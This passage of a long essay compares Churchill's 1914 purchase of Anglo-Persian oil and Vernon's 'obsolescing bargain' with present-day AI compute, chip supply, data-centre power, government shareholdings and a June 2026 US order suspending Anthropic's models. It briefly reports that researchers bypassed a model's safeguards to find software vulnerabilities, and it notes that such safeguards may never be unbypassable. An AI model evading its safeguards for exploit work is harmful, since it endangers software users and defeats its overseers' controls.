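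Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, later called the breakdown of such deals the "obsolescing bargain". Before anyone has found oil, the investor can walk away, so the host country has to offer generous terms. Suppose a company must spend £10 million on wells and a refinery that will earn £2 million a year above running costs for ten years. It will refuse any terms that leave it less than £1 million a year, because it would not recover its money. Once it has built the wells and refinery, it cannot move them, and it does better to stay for £200,000 a year than to leave with nothing. The host can then demand most of the earnings. By then it also knows that the oil is there, and it can invite other companies to bid.

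Vernon's idea explains why Persia wanted a new deal, but the 1933 settlement shows that a host country may not be able to use its advantage. Royalties made up at least a sixth of the government's revenue for many years, according to Time, so stopping production would have hurt Persia badly. The world also had too much oil during the Depression, and the company's largest shareholder was the British government, which had warships in the Persian Gulf.

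That advantage grew as the company did. By 1950 the company, renamed Anglo-Iranian in 1935, was the world's largest oil producer and supplied a quarter of Britain's oil, including fuel for the Navy (Time). Its refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. The Spectator (1951) reported a gross profit of £115 million for 1950 against £16 million in royalties to Iran, though it noted that some of the profit came from outside Iran. Iranians also accused the company of discriminating against them in employment. *Oil Nationalization and Managerial Response* (Abdelrehim, Maltby and Toms) examines both this charge and the division of profits.

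In December 1950 Saudi Arabia obtained half the profits of the American companies producing its oil. Anglo-Iranian made Iran a similar offer only at the last minute, and the Iranian government ignored it. Time quotes a British diplomat complaining that "50-50 has become a sacred cow". Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the company's Iranian operations in March 1951, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister soon afterwards.

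Britain answered with a boycott that cut off most of Iran's oil exports. In August 1953 the British and American intelligence services backed a coup that removed Mossadegh and greatly strengthened the shah. Under an agreement of 1954, a consortium of foreign companies ran the industry and shared the profits equally with Iran, which kept formal ownership of the oil. Anglo-Iranian, renamed British Petroleum that year, held 40% of the consortium, American companies another 40%, Shell 14% and a French company 6%. Churchill had bought control of Anglo-Persian, as British Petroleum was called in 1914, partly to keep it away from Shell, which was now its partner in Iran.

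State ownership gave the company a government that would fight for it, which is one reason the bargain lasted as long as it did. It also meant that Iranians who objected to the terms were objecting to a foreign state that took dividends, taxes and cheap fuel from their oil. Mossadegh might have nationalised a private British company too, but Britain would have found it easier to treat that as a commercial dispute. The Treasury's record of dividends does not include what Iranians lost in 1953.

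### The story in *The Prize*

Yergin published *The Prize* in 1990, and it won a Pulitzer Prize. In the podcast interview *Daniel Yergin* (2024), he told Dwarkesh Patel that he had planned to write it in two years but took seven. He first called it "The Prize of the Venture", from Churchill's passage about naval mastery, then shortened the title. Patel calls the book the best history of oil ever written.

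Yergin calls his chapter on the switch "The Fateful Plunge", another phrase from Churchill's memoir. Its section headings, listed by Penn State, run from "The Godfather of Oil" (Fisher) through "Speed!" and "The Shell Menace" to "Aid for Anglo-Persian" and "A Victory for Oil". The chapter presents oil as "an instrument of national policy, a strategic commodity", and ends with the outbreak of war weeks after the Commons vote.

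This order makes a good story, but it also makes the purchase look like a timely answer to the Navy's problem, which the supply figures do not support. Persia was a minor source throughout the war, and American oil kept the fleet moving. In the interview, Yergin said that critics of the switch feared depending on oil "from far away, from Persia". But the Admiralty had ordered the fast battleships two years before it bought into Anglo-Persian, and the objection then was to imported oil in general. He also said that all the Navy's ships ran on coal at the time, leaving out the oil-burning destroyers and submarines. These are simplifications made in conversation, and he did mention that Fisher and others were pushing Churchill.

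Yergin's larger claim, that the First World War "really established oil as a strategic commodity", is well supported. The war began with cavalry and ended with tanks, trucks and aircraft, and the Allies had far more fuel for them than Germany did. Gibson agrees that the warring powers grew more dependent on oil, but adds that vehicles and aircraft used much less of it than the Royal Navy did. The shortage of 1917 is good evidence for Yergin's claim, because it made the War Cabinet weigh oil against bread.

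The two historians disagree about Baku, the Russian oil centre that a small British force helped to hold for about six weeks in 1918. Yergin argues that keeping Baku's oil from Germany and its allies made a difference at a vital stage. Gibson doubts this, and has the stronger case given the dates, because capturing the city in early August instead of mid-September would not have saved the Ottoman Empire or Germany from defeat by November.

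The switch was a gamble, though it can easily look safe to a reader who knows that Britain won the war. In 1912 Churchill did not know that the United States would sell Britain oil while neutral, lend it money and then join the war, or that the Navy would adopt convoys in time. A few more months of shipping losses at the rate of spring 1917 might have left the fast battleships in harbour without fuel, and historians might now cite the switch as a warning.

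Churchill made this mistake about his own decision when he later wrote that his conclusions "stood the test of war". Before the war, the admirals on the Board had wanted a larger oil reserve, but he settled on six months of wartime consumption and trusted the Navy to keep imports coming. Jellicoe, who had been one of those admirals, blamed the decision for the speed restrictions of 1917, when by his account the reserve fell to eight weeks.

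## The comparison with AI, 2024 to 2026

### What Yergin and Patel said

Yergin discussed both Churchill and AI in his September 2024 interview with Patel, but neither man likened Churchill's decision to today's spending on AI. Patel introduced Churchill as a technological visionary, and Yergin briefly listed the advantages of oil for warships. Yergin added that Churchill later promoted the tank and understood the need to "constantly push for advantage".

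Churchill came up again almost an hour later, when Patel asked about wind and solar power. Yergin traced the basic premise of energy security to Churchill's rule about variety, and said that wind, solar and electric cars all help diversify supply. Later in the same answer, he said that the power system would need strengthening for data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. This is the closest the interview comes to connecting Churchill with AI, and the link is a varied electricity supply rather than a gamble on a new technology.

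Yergin cited a projection that data centres would use 10% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 4%. Total US demand had been growing by 0.35% a year, and he thought it might now grow by 2% or more. If it grew by 2% a year for six years, every 100 units of demand would become 112.6, and data centres' use would rise from 4 units to 11.3, accounting for more than half of the growth. In December 2024, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that data centres had used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

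Yergin did not think energy costs held back the economy in general, but he said electricity might limit the growth of AI in the near and medium term. Permits are slow, equipment is scarce, and fully training a power-line worker takes seven years. Patel pointed out that the demand is also concentrated, since a single site may need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Yergin said more efficient chips might ease the problem but had not done so yet.

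Patel also compared AI with a much earlier stage of the oil industry. For decades oil companies sold mainly kerosene for lamps, and petrol was a waste product until the car created a market for it. In 2024 a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, could cost 15 cents. Patel wondered what anyone would do with $100 billion worth, and suggested that using AI for research and chat might be like using oil for lamps. Yergin replied that he would like to ask Patel the same question. Unlike the kerosene sellers, who had plenty of oil, Churchill already knew how he wanted to use it but not where he would get it.

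### Yergin on government shareholdings

Yergin did later compare Churchill's policy with current American policy. GlobalMarkets' *US industrial policy* quotes him as saying at the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, that the US government's new shareholdings reminded him of Disraeli's purchase of Suez Canal shares in 1875 and Churchill's purchase of shares in Anglo-Persian. He almost certainly said this at the association's annual meeting in October 2025, since the article discusses deals from that summer and Bank of Finland's *Institute of International Finance, Annual Membership Meeting* (2025) lists a session there on 15 October.

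In July 2025 the government became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which produces rare earths, the metals used in magnets for electric cars, robots and weapons. In August it paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker. Yergin saw the MP Materials purchase as a message to the market, but warned that opening a major new mine takes 29 years. His comparison was about minerals and chips, and covered only the purchase of shares. He did not extend it to AI or to the switch from coal to oil, and the article does not mention AI developers.

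### Speed and compute

The most direct published case for comparing AI with oil concerns compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that compute resembles oil because it is valuable, scarce, concentrated in few hands and possible to control. For over a decade, models trained with more compute have scored better on tests, and OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on staff.

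The fast battleships, which IAPS does not mention, are a useful comparison. Churchill's designers could estimate from physics how much power a ship needed to reach 25 knots, whereas AI developers are extrapolating a trend, and IAPS concedes that nobody knows whether it will continue. But the trend has a longer record than the 15-inch gun had when Churchill ordered it untested.

An advantage in compute may not last long, either. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, for about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS answers that the leading companies use the same savings to train still larger models. It also rejects the claim that a chip shortage helps a country by forcing it to innovate. If it did, IAPS argues, governments would tax imported chips instead of competing for them. This competition is good evidence that buyers want chips, but it doesn't show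 whether the chips will repay their cost.

### Who can cut off the supply

Britain in 1914 could build the best battleships in the world but had to import the oil to run them. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, by IAPS's figures, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. This supply is more concentrated than Britain's oil supply was in 1918, when Britain expected to get four-fifths of its oil from the United States, but from many wells and several companies.

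Losing the supply would have different effects, though. A battleship without oil cannot move, while a data centre that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones, so it would fall behind before it stopped working. In this respect chips are more like a ship's boilers than its fuel. The equivalent of the fuel is electricity, which the United States largely generates for itself.

Britain now depends on American companies for AI models and the cloud services that much of its government uses. In *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026), Roa Powell of the think tank IPPR said that nobody yet knew how easily the United States could withdraw Britain's access to AI, a question that was answered in June 2026.

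Anthropic, an American AI company, released two models on 9 June 2026: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

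Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, ending what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a standoff. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable future models. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

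While the models were still down, Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, warned that for a country renting its AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". Hazell works on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, and so has an interest in arguing for more of them. The order showed that the United States could cut off its allies within hours. But it was a mild test of how much damage a cutoff could do, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working.

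If the United States had refused to sell Britain oil during the First World War, the oil in the Navy's tanks would have given Britain some time to respond. Users of Fable 5 had no reserve. Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that a country can store petroleum but cannot stockpile the output of an AI model. The nearest equivalent to a full oil tank would be a copy of an openly published model and enough chips in the country to run it.

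Churchill's rule about variety is also harder to apply to AI. A British firm can move from Anthropic to OpenAI, but both answer to the US government, so having two suppliers does not give it two independent sources. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, has described AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience", which is close to Churchill's policy. Josh Simons, a Labour MP whom Martin also interviewed, thinks Britain was wrong to assume that diverse suppliers would keep its energy secure. The oil shortage of 1917 supports his view, because more sellers would not have prevented it.

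Britain was trying to reduce its dependence before the order came. Earlier that week Kendall had launched a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, according to Hazell. The plan commits £150 million in advance to buying new chips for running AI models. This resembles the Navy's long contract with Anglo-Persian, because a promised customer makes it easier for a supplier to invest. Such chips might give Britain something other countries need. For now, Isambard-AI runs on 5,400 chips from Nvidia, an American company.

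### Building before the supply is secure

Churchill ordered the first oil-fired fast battleships in 1912 but did not have the Persian oil contract until 1914. Data-centre developers run a similar risk if they buy chips before they have the electricity to run them. Leicht thinks Western countries could end up with enough chips but too few data centres and too little power. The Navy feared a similar problem in 1917, when it had the ships but risked running short of oil to fuel them.

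Their problem may be easier to solve than the Navy's was. A battleship built for oil could not go back to coal, but a data centre can use electricity from gas, nuclear, wind or solar power, so Yergin's advice to diversify applies well. Delay is still expensive, because a chip that waits two years for a grid connection has lost much of its useful life.

Leicht mainly criticises governments for buying chips before deciding what to do with them. A country might want to run sensitive services at home, meet all its domestic demand, train specialised models or compete with the leading developers. Each aim requires a different number and mix of chips, and some require much tighter security. Most of the national projects he examined planned for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips without a clear aim, whereas Churchill had the War College's calculation of the speed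 he needed.

### The state as shareholder

The Intel purchase and a proposed government stake in OpenAI differ from the Anglo-Persian purchase in most of their terms.

| | Anglo-Persian, 1914 | Intel, 2025 | OpenAI, proposed in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government's share | 51% | About 10% | 5% |
| Payment | £2 million for new ordinary shares | $8.9 billion from existing grant funds | None; OpenAI would give the shares |
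| Control | Two directors with a veto | Passive, with no board seat | Undecided |
| Legislature | The Commons approved the money | No new vote | Probably needs an act of Congress |

The motive for the Intel purchase is closer to Churchill's. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast hosted by Patterson and Mallaby, describes the purchase as a way to reduce American dependence on Taiwanese chips. Like Churchill, the government invested in a weak company to get another source of supply. But the Navy also became Anglo-Persian's largest guaranteed customer, whereas the Commerce Secretary telephoned the heads of other technology companies and urged them to buy Intel's chips, according to a New York Times report that Mallaby recounts.

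Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by the summer of 2026, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes that chip stocks in general had risen too. Mallaby doubts that the government needed shares to help Intel, and the same question applies to Britain's stake in Anglo-Persian. Neither Intel's higher share price nor Anglo-Persian's dividends can show whether a government stake was necessary.

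As of July 2026, the OpenAI talks were "very preliminary", according to Axios. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presents the stake as a way for the public to share in the gains from AI. Churchill used a similar argument for buying Anglo-Persian shares, but the Navy's need for oil mattered more. The United States has several leading AI developers and does not need to own part of one to secure its supply of AI.

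Mallaby suspects that OpenAI wants to show investors that it has the government's support before it sells shares to the public. If so, Altman's position is a little like that of Greenway, who wanted the state's support for a company short of money. Patterson disagrees and thinks OpenAI can raise all the capital it needs.

The stake would also create a conflict of interest. The government was already deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and as a shareholder it would profit from approving a release. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a government stake much closer in size to Churchill's. Churchill paid for his shares, but under Sanders's proposal the government would get them through a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, paid in shares that carry votes and board seats.

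Congress set aside the Intel money in 2022 as grants for chipmaking, and a lawsuit now argues that the government needed specific permission to become a part-owner. Churchill's purchase required Parliament's approval.

### Why owning chips is unlike owning a well

Leicht doubts that many countries can become "AI oil states", partly because chips wear out and newer ones overtake them within a few years, while oil can be left in the ground for decades. Scale is another obstacle. A major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world production. He estimates that, if everything went well, the United Arab Emirates might reach 5 to 10% of the world's compute through its 2025 deal for American chips, while the European Union's main projects, together with France's, would reach perhaps 2%.

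He calls compute very important, but he thinks the lasting advantage comes from being able to get new chips running quickly and cheaply, which takes abundant power and little political resistance. On this view, a Gulf state's real asset is again its energy.

The short life of chips also changes the obsolescing bargain. Yergin told Patel that host countries end up demanding a new deal for every kind of natural resource. But a government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips, and the supplier could refuse to sell them. The supplier therefore keeps much of the power that Anglo-Persian eventually lost. Leicht calls such a seizure strategic suicide in ordinary times, but he thinks that in a conflict between the United States and China even a temporary gain of two million advanced chips could matter.

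*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares countries that buy "sovereign AI", which is meant to be under their own control, with countries that granted oil concessions. In this comparison, the buyer is like Persia rather than the Royal Navy. Nvidia and the big American cloud companies market data centres and services as "sovereign", much as the American oil company Aramco once described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation. The buyer provides land and power, but the seller may still control the technology and be able to switch it off.

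Yew and colleagues also draw on research into Anglo-Persian's royalty formulas. These were so technical that disputes centred on how to calculate Iran's share, which helped the company avoid the larger question of who controlled the oil. They see a similar risk in encryption and other "sovereignty controls" that cloud companies sell, because a government can keep its data in the country and still be unable to inspect how the service works.

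They acknowledge a weakness in their comparison. Oil companies went abroad to extract something the host country already had, while AI companies are selling something it lacks. A government can turn down a sovereign AI contract or buy from several sellers, whereas Persia could not move its oilfield. The warning is strongest where a country hands over scarce electricity and valuable data, and where it would have to rebuild its public services to leave the supplier later.

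### Private bets on a less predictable technology

The Admiralty was one buyer with one purpose, and it spent public money. Private companies make most of today's large investments in AI, and they sell to customers with very different aims. If demand is lower than expected, their investors can stop funding them, whereas the Navy could not stop buying oil in the middle of a war.

An industry can also benefit a country while losing money for its investors. Yergin told Patel that American shale companies pursued growth for its own sake until about 2017, when their investors began to demand returns. The oil they produced still helped free the United States from its dependence on imports. Patel saw a similar pattern in the internet bubble of the 1990s, when many people lost money on a technology that changed the world. AI could therefore prove as important as oil even if many of its investors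 lose money.

Oil was also more predictable than AI. It was flammable and could leak, but engineers knew how it would behave in a furnace. AI developers cannot be sure how a model will behave in every situation or what a determined user will get it to do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that developers probably cannot make any model's safeguards impossible to bypass. Officials issued the June order cutting off the supply because they feared what the product could do. A government that secures more AI must also control it, and a larger supply could make that harder.
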